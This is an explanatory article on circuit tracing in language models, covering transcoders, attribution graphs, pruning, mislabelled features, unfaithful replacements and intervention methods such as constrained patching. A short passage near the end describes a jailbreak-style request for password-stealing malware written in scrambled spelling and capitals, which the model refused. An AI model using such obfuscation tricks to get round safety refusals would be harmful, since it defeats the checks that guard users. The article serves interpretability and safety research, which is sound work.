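# Circuit tracing as hypothesis generation and intervention as its test

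## How researchers trace a circuit and then test it

Circuit tracing is a method for studying how a language model computes its output. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the effort to describe the inner workings of neural networks in terms people can follow. A circuit is a set of parts inside a model, together with the connections through which they produce some behaviour. Researchers usually begin by drawing an attribution graph for one prompt, which maps how internal units influenced one another and the output, and use it to propose a mechanism. They then test the mechanism with an intervention, a deliberate change to the model's internal activity, to see whether the rest of the model responds as the mechanism implies.

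Researchers need the second stage, intervention, because the map describes a more readable approximation of the model, and an approximation can produce the same output through a different mechanism. They also can't check the map against a design document, because developers train language models on data instead of programming them. Anthropic's post *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* calls the strategies that models learn in training "inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

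### Layers, neurons and features

Current language models are transformers, which take in text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and predict the next token. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, so the position of the last word in a prompt can receive information from a name several words back. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then uses a bank of neurons to process the information at each position separately.

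Both parts add their output to the vector that came in. In the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, the vector at layer $l$ and token position $t$ changes in two steps:

$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}\left(x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)};\, x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,1:t)}\right)$$

$$x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\left(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\right)$$

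Here $h$ runs over the layer's attention heads, the separate units that each move some of the information. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Because it is a sum, they can split its value at any point into the contributions of everything earlier, and so ask how much an early component contributed to a later one. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary.

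The neurons in the MLPs are poor units to study because most of them are polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to many unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many neurons and each neuron helps represent many concepts. A list of the neurons active on a prompt therefore explains very little.

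Sparse coding methods avoid this problem by learning a new set of units. Researchers train a second, wider network on the model's internal activity and penalise it for using many units at once. The resulting units, called features, are each active on few inputs and often correspond to a concept that a person can name. The full set from one training run is called a dictionary. To find out what a feature represents, a researcher usually reads the passages of text on which it is most active. This takes judgement, but it often works. Dunefsky and colleagues rated 50 features from each of two kinds of dictionary, without knowing which kind each came from, and found an interpretable pattern in 41 of one kind and 38 of the other.

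The 38 came from a sparse autoencoder, which learns to rebuild the model's activity at one point from a few features. Sparse autoencoders are good at describing what is present in a model at a given moment, but they are awkward for tracing circuits because a feature before an MLP affects a feature after it through a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A researcher can measure the effect on one input (say, that a feature for Polish surnames switched on a later feature) and still not know whether English surnames would do the same.

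The 41 came from a transcoder, which learns to reproduce what the MLP does. It takes the MLP's input $x$ and tries to predict the MLP's output:

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $z(x)$ is the activation of one feature. A row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, the feature's encoder vector, determines how strongly the feature responds to the input, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. A column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, the decoder vector, is what the feature writes back into the model, scaled by its activation. Training minimises

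$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda_1 \|z(x)\|_1$$

where the first term punishes wrong predictions and the second punishes activity, with $\lambda_1$ setting the trade between them. Once training is over, the overlap between one feature's decoder vector and a later feature's encoder vector is a fixed number, the same for every prompt. Researchers can also multiply a feature's encoder vector by the model's token embeddings to see which tokens would switch it on directly. For one early feature in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that the field uses as a test subject, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". No one had to read a single prompt to guess what it responds to.

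Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea to a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLPs with these features produces a replacement model, which only roughly copies the original. With their largest CLT for an 18-layer research model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, from a set that excluded tokens the original predicted easily. To study a particular prompt, they therefore build a local replacement model, which adds back whatever the CLT failed to reconstruct, as uninterpretable error nodes, and holds the attention patterns at the values the original computed for that prompt. Its output matches the original's exactly.

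Two networks whose outputs match on a prompt can still produce different outputs once someone perturbs them. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and drifts from it further away.

### Model biology

The case studies that use these tools are called model biology. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) explain that a simple training procedure produces intricate mechanisms, much as the simple principles of evolution produce intricate organisms. On this view, researchers should study a trained model as biologists studied organisms after the invention of the microscope, by looking closely at particular specimens and describing what they find. Features correspond to cells in this comparison, but the researchers warn against taking it too far because a feature, unlike a cell, is not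 well defined.

The phrase has spread beyond Anthropic. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that he wants interpretability researchers to do "model biology" on systems that show worrying behaviour, to find out whether the worry is justified.

Lindsey and colleagues present their cases as existence proofs, meaning evidence that a certain mechanism operates in a certain context, with no guarantee that it operates elsewhere. They estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, so they do not show how often tracing works. Even in these cases, the described mechanism covers only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

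Lindsey and colleagues want to look at a model with as few assumptions as possible and perhaps be surprised, instead of testing a list of ideas drawn up beforehand. They argue that testing a hypothesis is often easier than coming up with it. Once somebody has the right idea about a mechanism, a simple tool such as a linear probe (a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity) may be enough to check it, but having the idea gets harder as models get more capable. When tracing works, a practised reader can spot key mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes and get the overall picture in an hour or two, though the follow-up tests take longer. They think the approach revealed things that people would not have guessed, but they call this a subjective answer and note that they neither preregistered hypotheses nor ran a blinded comparison.

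### From single hypotheses to open-ended tracing

Earlier circuit research mostly began with a hypothesis. According to Ameisen and colleagues, the work was largely manual, and each behaviour needed its own specific hypothesis and a test built for it. A common tool was activation patching, in which a researcher records the activity of a component on one prompt and inserts it while the model processes another. If the output changes accordingly, the component probably carries the relevant information. Researchers used the technique to pinpoint where models store particular facts, but they also learned to be cautious about such findings. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) reports that even when there is strong evidence that a concept sits in one part of a model, changing a different part sometimes changes what the model outputs about it.

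A typical result of this period concerns prompts like "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where a sensible continuation is a later year. Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied this behaviour in GPT-2 small in 2023 and found that one MLP, in layer 10, was responsible for much of it. The same year, Conmy and colleagues automated the search with a procedure that patches components one after another and keeps those that matter for a given task. Others then sped it up by using gradients to estimate each patch's effect. All of these methods start from a behaviour the researcher has already chosen, and the automated ones identify important components but not what those components compute.

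In 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues returned to interpretable units. Their algorithm starts from one transcoder feature, finds the earlier features that contributed most to it, and repeats the step on each of those. To test whether they could learn something new from the resulting circuits, they ran nine blind case studies. In each, they tried to work out what a randomly chosen feature responds to by looking at circuits and the fixed connections between features, without seeing the tokens of any prompt. They hid the text because they worried about confirmation bias, where a researcher who has already read the examples looks for a circuit that fits them.

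One of the nine concerned feature 355 in the layer-8 transcoder of GPT-2 small. Tracing back from it, the researchers found contributions from features for a semicolon at the current position, a year just before it, a surname before that, and an opening bracket a few tokens earlier. They guessed that the feature responds to semicolons inside academic citations. They then looked at its top examples, which included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". This is a good early example of keeping hypothesis and evidence apart, because they made the guess before seeing the examples. However, the examples confirmed only a claim about when the feature is active. The researchers didn't change anything inside the model, so they didn't test whether GPT-2 small itself builds up the citation in the way the transcoder circuit suggests.

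They also returned to the "17" prompts and compared how well transcoder features and neurons describe layer 10. A handful of features recovered most of the original performance, while it took many more neurons to do the same. But when they added features back one by one, performance fell sharply at the 24th, a feature that raised all the candidate years about equally. Evidently a transcoder can approximate a layer well overall and still contain features that impair the computation being studied.

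The workflow took its present form in March 2025, when Anthropic published two papers on the same day. Ameisen and colleagues described the method, including the cross-layer transcoder, error nodes, a procedure for pruning graphs to a readable size, and an interactive viewer. Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, using a dictionary of 30 million features. Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public version. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski built it in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Decode Research added a web interface on its Neuronpedia site, so anyone could trace circuits in small open models such as Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b.

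The library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) computes attribution graphs, displays them for annotation, and lets the user set features to arbitrary values to see how the output changes. It now works with larger open models, including versions of Gemma-3 with up to 27 billion parameters. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses it to find feature circuits, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the procedure to a model that takes images as well as text. Tracing is now automatic, but in the vision-language study human experts still derive the final circuit from the graph.

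### The Dallas prompt

Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method with an unfinished sentence, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Given this prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". A person would get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. A language model might do the same, or it might have memorised the answer from similar sentences in its training data. The output would be "Austin" either way, so it cannot show which process the model used.

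The researchers traced back from "Austin" and read the features in the graph. Many seemed to play the same role on this prompt, so they grouped these by hand into sets called supernodes. The grouping takes some judgement. For example, one of the Texas features is active on text about law and government in the state, and they counted it under "Texas" even though the legal side has no bearing on this question. Other groups were "Dallas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The last two contain what they call output features, which make a certain word or kind of word more likely to come next.

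Grouping the features makes the graph easy to read. "Dallas" promotes "Texas", and "capital" promotes "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" both promote "say Austin", which promotes the output. This is the two-step route, but so far it has been shown only in the local replacement model.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the circuit in the original model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, by inhibiting one group of features at a time. They set that group's features to a negative multiple of their normal activity using constrained patching, which fixes MLP outputs up to a chosen layer and lets the model run freely after it. Then they measured the effect on the other groups and on the model's output.

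| Inhibited group | Groups that weakened | Group that stayed largely the same |
|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | "Texas", "say Austin" | "say a capital" |
| "capital" | "say a capital", "say Austin" | "Texas" |

The last column matters at least as much as the middle one. A strong enough intervention on almost any part of a neural network will worsen its output, so a drop in "say Austin" alone would prove little. Here the effects followed the connections in the graph and mostly left the other branch unchanged. The changes in output also made sense: with "Dallas" inhibited, the model named other state capitals, as though it still represented the question but no longer the place, and with "say a capital" inhibited, it produced words that were not capitals.

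Swapping in a different state is a stricter test than inhibition alone. If the answer depends on an intermediate Texas step, replacing Texas with another state should produce that state's capital. Lindsey and colleagues traced a second prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and got a graph of the same shape, with "California" in place of "Texas" and "say Sacramento" in place of "say Austin". When they returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model output "Sacramento".

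This is much better evidence than the inhibition results. The prompt was still about Dallas, yet the intervention produced the specific answer that the hypothesis predicted, which damage alone would be very unlikely to do. Swaps with other places also worked, although the researchers had to inject the new features more strongly for some places that were not US states. This suggests that those features fit less naturally into the circuit, but it could also mean that success depends partly on the strength of the intervention.

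The graph also contained direct positive connections from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features, which the simple diagram leaves out. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that genuine two-step reasoning coexists with this shortcut. Inhibiting "Dallas" cannot distinguish the two routes, because both begin there. The swap is somewhat more informative. It left the Dallas features in place and the output still changed to Sacramento, so at the strengths used, the state features outweighed any contribution from the shortcut. But the swap does not show how much of the original "Austin" came by each route. The Texas features also had direct connections to the output that bypassed "say Austin". If the California features have similar connections to "Sacramento", they may have produced the answer partly without the later steps in the diagram.

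One question about this result, and about the workflow in general, is whether the test was separate from the search. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects of any intervention, so they could not regroup features afterwards to make the results look tidier. But researchers can leave other choices open, such as the strength of the intervention, the layers at which to apply it, the prompts to report, and what outcome would count as a failure. If they make these choices while watching the output, they are still exploring.

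The test was only partly independent of the tool. The researchers intervened in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself, so "Sacramento" was the original model's output, not its approximation's. But the features they suppressed and injected came from the same dictionary that had produced the graph. If that dictionary divides the model into the wrong parts, those parts will appear in the graph and the researchers will then intervene on them. Fixing every choice in advance would not remove this problem, and a researcher who confirmed a mechanism with an unrelated method could still have tried a dozen settings to find one that worked.

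## What an attribution graph claims about a model

How much researchers could establish from the Dallas graph before any intervention depends on how they build a graph from a dictionary. Most of the construction is exact arithmetic, but it describes a substitute for the model.

### From the transcoder to a local replacement model

A CLT has a set of features for every layer of the original model. Ameisen and colleagues compute the features at layer $\ell$ from the residual stream at that layer, $x^{\ell}$, with an encoder matrix:

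$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right)$$

Each entry of $a^{\ell}$ is the activation of one feature, and the input to JumpReLU is the feature's pre-activation. JumpReLU leaves a pre-activation unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise outputs zero, so a weak match leaves the feature off.

Each feature has a separate decoder vector for its own layer and for every later one. The CLT's estimate of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ adds up what all the features at that layer and earlier layers write to it:

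$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Training minimises the sum of two losses. One is the reconstruction error, where $y^{\ell}$ is the MLP's true output, and the other is a penalty on activity:

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left\|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\right\|^2, \qquad L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\left(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\, a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

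Here $N$ is the number of features per layer, and $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is all of feature $i$'s decoder vectors joined end to end. The researcher chooses the constants $\lambda$ and $c$. Since tanh levels off, a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the penalty behaves roughly like a count of active features. Neither loss depends on how the original MLP computed its output.

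Ameisen and colleagues build the replacement model by substituting $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ for the MLP output at every layer, while attention works as usual. An error in an early layer changes the residual stream that later features read. The CLT never saw these altered inputs in training, so errors compound. That helps to explain why the largest CLT for the 18-layer research model, with 10 million features, matched the original's top token on only about 50% of test prompts. The test was also harder than ordinary text, since the researchers kept only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The models, transcoders and prompts all differ, so the two numbers can't be used to rank the tools, but the gap between them is a good reason not to treat either as a general measure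 of fit.

The same CLT had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, averaged across layers, with 88 features active on a typical token. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the subject of the Dallas study, had an error of 21.7% with 235 features active, so the better-known results come from a less accurate CLT. Open-source CLTs are in a similar range. Those in *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) explain roughly 70 to 80% of the variance in GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

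Low reconstruction error is also an imperfect guide to whether the replacement behaves like the original. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the most active neurons in each MLP of Gemma 3 4B and trained a linear map to correct the output. The resulting model reconstructed the MLP outputs much worse than transcoders did, yet its next-token probabilities were closer to the original's. They conclude that some of what transcoders capture does not affect the model's behaviour.

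The local replacement model closes the remaining gap for a single prompt. Besides the attention patterns, Ameisen and colleagues hold fixed the normalisation denominators, the numbers by which the model rescales the residual stream before each part reads it. The error term at each layer and token position is the part of the MLP output that the CLT missed:

$$e^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$$

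At each layer, the features and the error add up to $\hat{y}^{\ell} + e^{\ell} = y^{\ell}$, so every later activation and the final output match the original model's.

### Nodes and edges

The attribution graph is a map of this local replacement model. Its nodes are the input tokens, the features active at each position, the error terms, and the most likely next tokens. An edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

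$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the virtual weight, the amount by which one unit of source activation directly changes the target's pre-activation. Between two features it is

$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} J_{c_s,\ell \,\to\, c_t,\ell_t}\; W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$$

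The source writes a decoder vector at each layer $\ell$ between its own layer and the target's. The matrix $J$ describes how that vector travels from token position $c_s$ to position $c_t$, through residual connections and attention heads but not through any other MLP. The target's encoder vector then picks out the part of the signal that the target responds to.

The virtual weight along the residual stream alone is the same for every prompt, as in Dunefsky and colleagues' transcoders. The full weight also includes paths through attention, so it depends on where the model attended on the specific prompt.

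A feature's pre-activation is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. The reason is that an encoder takes a dot product with the residual stream, and the residual stream is itself a sum. In the local replacement model, everything in that sum began as a token embedding, a feature's decoder vector multiplied by its activation, or an error term. Attention, once frozen, only moves these contributions between positions and transforms them linearly. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so

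$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t} = \sum_{s} a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

with $a_s = 1$ for token and error nodes. If a feature receives $+3$ from one source, $+2$ from another and $-1$ from an error node, its pre-activation is 4 and there is nothing left to explain.

This sum does not show whether an input was necessary for the feature to be active. If the feature's threshold were 0.5, for example, it would have stayed on without either of its positive inputs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about transcoder attributions in general. The calculation assumes that the target is active, so a large edge does not establish that the source activated it.

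### An acronym for a group that does not exist

Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate the method on the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The group is fictional, so the model is unlikely to have memorised its acronym. "DAG" is a single token, so the model has to produce all three letters at once.

The graph has three main paths, one from each remaining word. Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote features for saying that word's first letter in the right place in the acronym. These promote a group labelled "say DAG", which promotes the output. The graph also has an intermediate group for "say DA_", and each group has direct edges to the output. Features that represent being inside an acronym, or inside one that starts with N, also raise the score of "DAG".

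Several boxes in the published diagram stand for more than one feature. For example, three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. All that matters about them for this prompt is that the word starts with D, and all three have positive edges to the same later nodes, so the researchers group them into one supernode. They tried to automate the grouping, but no automatic method covered all the cases they needed.

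"National" has very little influence on the output in this graph. The researchers suspect that it acts mainly by changing where the model attends, which the method does not explain. A reader who took the graph as complete would conclude that the first word hardly matters.

### Pruning

Nobody can read the raw graph, which can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Researchers therefore need to rank the nodes, and direct edges to the output are a poor guide because many important features act through others. Ameisen and colleagues replace each edge weight with its absolute value and rescale the inputs to every node so that they sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix $A$, with a row for each target and a column for each source. An entry of $A^2$ adds up the strengths of all two-step paths between a pair of nodes, $A^3$ does the same for three-step paths, and so on. The total over paths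 of every length is the indirect influence matrix:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The series ends by itself because edges only run forward through the model, so no path can loop.

In a small graph with made-up numbers, the output "DAG" receives 0.6 of its input from "say DAG" and 0.4 directly from "Digital", while "say DAG" receives half its input from "Digital" and half from "Analytics". The influence of "Digital" on the output is then $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.7$. "Analytics" has no direct edge to the output, but it has an influence of $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$ through "say DAG".

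The pruning algorithm calculates this influence for every node, weighting candidate next tokens by their probabilities if the graph includes several. It keeps the most influential nodes that together account for 80% of the total influence. Then it recalculates the influences and scores each remaining edge by its share of the target node's input multiplied by the target's influence. It keeps the highest-scoring edges that together make up 98% of the total score. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

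Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary. They chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read. The choice makes a large difference to what a reader sees, as their figures for another made-up acronym show:

| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
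| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features and tokens in the graph. Input from error nodes and pruned nodes counts as missing.

Taking absolute values also means that a path that raises a token's score and another that lowers it by the same amount both add to a node's influence, although their effects cancel. Influence is therefore a reasonable way to decide which nodes to look at, but it does not predict what would happen if a researcher removed one.

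### Four claims in one diagram

A researcher who says, based on the finished diagram, that the 18-layer model finds the D through its "Digital" features is committed to four claims: these features matter for the output, they raise the activity of the first-letter features, both labels are correct, and the original model works this way.

The evidence for these claims varies widely in strength. The direct effect of one feature on another can be computed exactly in the local replacement model. Which features matter is less certain, even in that model, because the selection depends on an unsigned influence score and a threshold chosen by hand. The labels depend on human judgement, and constructing the graph provides no evidence that the original model uses the same mechanism.

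### When a label is wrong

Researchers label a feature by looking at the text on which it is active, the tokens it promotes and the features connected to it. In most areas they can't check the label exhaustively, but in arithmetic they can run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plot exactly when the feature is active.

Ameisen and colleagues did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that they had made numerous mistakes when they labelled features from text examples alone. One feature is active when the numbers being added end in 6 and 9. They had first read it as a feature for sums that end in 5, because of what came after it in the examples. Both labels fit the prompt "calc: 36+59=". A prompt with 37+58 distinguishes them, because the sum also ends in 5 but the numbers being added end in 7 and 8.

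The error is more than a loose description, because it puts a step of the calculation in the wrong place. A feature that reads directly from the two numbers has a pre-activation made of one contribution from each. It follows that

$$h(6, 9) + h(7, 8) = h(6, 8) + h(7, 9)$$

If the feature is above its threshold for both sums on the left, it must be above it for at least one on the right, and those end in 4 and 6. So no feature can detect "ends in 5" directly from the digits. The model must use intermediate features, such as "6 + 9" and "7 + 8", which each pass their result to a more general feature for sums ending in 5. With the wrong label, the explanation omits this intermediate step.

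Labels can also be too broad. The researchers collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during". A true "say 'during'" feature would be active on all of them, but each feature they found was active on only some, and the features became more specific as the CLT got larger. In another graph, they included a feature in the "Michael Jordan" group although it responds more strongly to "synergy". That label may be harmless on a prompt about basketball, but it would mislead anyone who met the feature elsewhere. Ameisen and colleagues admit that if they could mislabel features for addition, they should expect to do worse with dozens of slightly different features for refusing a request.

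### Why an exact match proves so little

The exact match between the outputs of the local replacement model and the original is no evidence that the two share a mechanism. If a CLT were filled with random vectors, its reconstructions would be useless, but the error terms would make up the whole difference and the outputs would still agree. Shi and colleagues also attribute the match to the error nodes, which absorb whatever the transcoders fail to capture.

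Small error terms would be better evidence, since the features would then be doing most of the work. Even so, a transcoder can reconstruct a layer's outputs well and get there by a different route. Chris Olah, a co-author of the circuit-tracing papers, built a small example. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, started with a network that takes the absolute value of each number in a list. It does so with two neurons per number:

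$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs learned these same units. Olah then made one input, a list with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, recur in the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that detected this list as a whole and produced the right answer for it. The original network has no such unit and handles the three numbers separately. The transcoder learned the extra feature because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for three. An attribution graph for that input would wrongly show the network recalling a memorised item.

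Olah presents this as a preliminary note and suggests a possible remedy, which is to train the transcoder with an added penalty for differences between its Jacobian and the MLP's, meaning differences in how their outputs respond to small changes in the input. This removed the memorised feature in the toy model. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the same kind of agreement on Gemma 3 4B, using per-layer transcoders that had not been trained to match Jacobians, and got about 0.3, where 1 is perfect alignment. It's hard to say how bad that is, because Olah expects superposition to blur a real model's Jacobian, so a good transcoder should not match it perfectly. But 0.3 is low enough that the transcoders and the MLPs could be using quite different mechanisms.

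Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) can also reconstruct a model's layers while missing a step in its computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this on a network whose weights the researchers set by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The first layer computes the two XORs, each of which is true when its inputs differ, and the second layer combines them. The CLT they trained on this network reconstructed both layers perfectly but used no second-layer features. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network recovered both steps.

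The sparsity penalty causes this. It depends on the norm of all of a feature's decoder vectors joined together, so a feature that writes equally strongly to $n$ layers has a norm only $\sqrt{n}$ times that of a feature that writes to one. Using $n$ separate features would make the penalty about $n$ times as large. Training therefore tends to produce early features that write far ahead rather than features that represent intermediate steps. A lookup table is unusually easy to learn with only 16 possible inputs, so the toy model doesn't show how often this happens in a language model.

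Ameisen and colleagues compare two graphs for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The per-layer graph contains a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce one another, while the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) graph replaces the chain with a few early features. They count the shorter graph as an advantage because it is easier to read, but acknowledge that it would be unfaithful if the original model really goes through the chain.

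In *Unfaithful Circuits*, the two kinds of transcoder led to different theories of how Gemma-2-2B recites the MIT software licence. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". The per-layer graph included features for lists of present-tense verbs, which suggested that the model relies on general grammar with a small memorised correction. The CLT graph traced the prediction mostly to features in the first two layers, which suggested pure memorisation. The researchers found no counterpart to the verb-list features in the CLT, yet steering those features made the model predict "selling" instead, and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had invented. This evidence leads me to expect an intermediate grammatical step, but the researchers concede that they have no ground truth and that the CLT could be right in this case.

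Telling the mechanisms apart requires making the same change in both models and comparing their responses. The responses agree fairly well one layer after the change and progressively less in later layers.

### What the graph cannot suggest

A mechanism can also be missing from the graph, leaving the researcher with no hypothesis to test. Frozen attention is the most common reason. An attention head determines which earlier positions to read and what information to copy from them. The graph includes the copied information but not why the head read from those positions.

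Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has edges from features on the earlier "Sally" to the output. Researchers already know how this kind of copying works in small models: an induction head searches for an earlier occurrence of the current word, here "Aunt", and attends to the word that followed it. The graph omits that search, so in this respect we learn less from it than from older methods.

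The problem is worse for a multiple-choice question, because the mechanism is hard to guess. Asked in what year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B, the model answers "B". The graph traces this answer to a feature on the tokens after "(B)" but omits how the model works out that 1945 is correct. The researchers investigated further and found three features that seem to mark correct answers, and interventions showed that these features were important. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many cases frozen attention makes their graphs essentially useless. Later work tries to extend attribution to attention.

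Error nodes hide mechanisms in a different way. They pass activity on to other nodes but have no inputs, so any path traced back to one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for password-stealing malware, using scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. They wanted to trace the refusal back to the words that triggered it, but almost every node on the scrambled tokens was an error node. The CLT was trained on little text like this and probably reconstructed it badly. Attempts to get around a model's safeguards often use strange text, so the method may fail on some of the prompts that safety researchers most want to understand.

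An attribution graph includes only active features, although a model's answer may depend on a feature being off. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are inactive, so the graph omits both them and their suppression. The researchers found these features by pairing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and focusing on features active on at least one prompt in each pair. A researcher can add such features to a graph by hand, but needs some idea of which to choose from the tens of millions that are inactive on any given prompt.

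## What an intervention tests and what it confirms by construction

A researcher who doubts a graph can change a feature in the original model and measure what happens. Some of the measurements will match the graph even if it is badly wrong about the model, because the graph's direct effects come from multiplying the dictionary's decoder and encoder vectors, and the usual experiment repeats that multiplication. The other measurements do test the graph, so it is important to tell the two kinds apart.

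### Ways to change a feature

Most interventions on an active feature multiply its activation by a factor $M$. Setting $M = 0$ ablates the feature, and setting $M > 1$ makes it more active, which *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* calls amplification.

In the circuit-tracing papers, inhibition usually means multiplying a feature's activation by a negative factor. Ameisen and colleagues mostly use $M = -1$, which reverses the feature's output and so changes that output twice as much as ablation would. JumpReLU never outputs a negative number, so no prompt could give the feature a negative activation. They use negative factors anyway because setting features to zero often isn't enough to change the model's output.

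Injection activates a feature that was off. Multiplying its activation of zero by any factor would leave it at zero, so the researcher has to choose a value, often guided by the feature's activation on another prompt. Claude 3.5 Haiku normally declines to say which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays. When Lindsey and colleagues injected features for knowing the answer, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

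A swap inhibits one group of features and injects another. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku in English, French and Chinese for the opposite of "small". They replaced the antonym features with synonym features found on an English prompt, and the model produced a synonym in the language of each prompt.

Ablation and inhibition test whether the model depends on a feature for some effect, while injection tests whether the feature can produce that effect. A swap partly tests both, and it usually comes with a prediction of a specific new answer, which makes the test easier to fail.

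### Constrained patching, step by step

A CLT feature writes to many layers, so the researcher has to decide where to apply the change. Changing what it writes at a single layer would alter only part of an edge, because each edge adds up the feature's writes to every layer before the target. Ameisen and colleagues therefore change a range of layers at once in constrained patching, the method behind the Dallas results:

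1. They run the original model on the prompt and record the attention patterns, the MLP outputs and the feature activations.
2. They choose the features to change, the factor $M$ and the last layer of the range, called the intervention layer.
3. For each layer in the range, they calculate a new MLP output in which the feature's contribution has its altered size:

$$\tilde{y}^{\ell} = y^{\ell} + (M-1)\,a_s\,W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}$$

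4. They run the model again with the MLP outputs in the range fixed at these values and the attention patterns fixed at those from the first run.
5. After the range, the original model's MLPs compute their outputs from the altered residual stream. The researchers use the dictionary's encoders to read the features' new activations and then look at the output.

Running the model normally and adding the change to the residual stream at each layer would be simpler, but it can count the effect twice. Suppose a layer-1 feature writes one unit to the MLP output at layer 2 and one at layer 3, and the original layer-3 MLP produces its unit only because it reads the unit from layer 2. Ablating the feature should reduce the total from 2 to 0.

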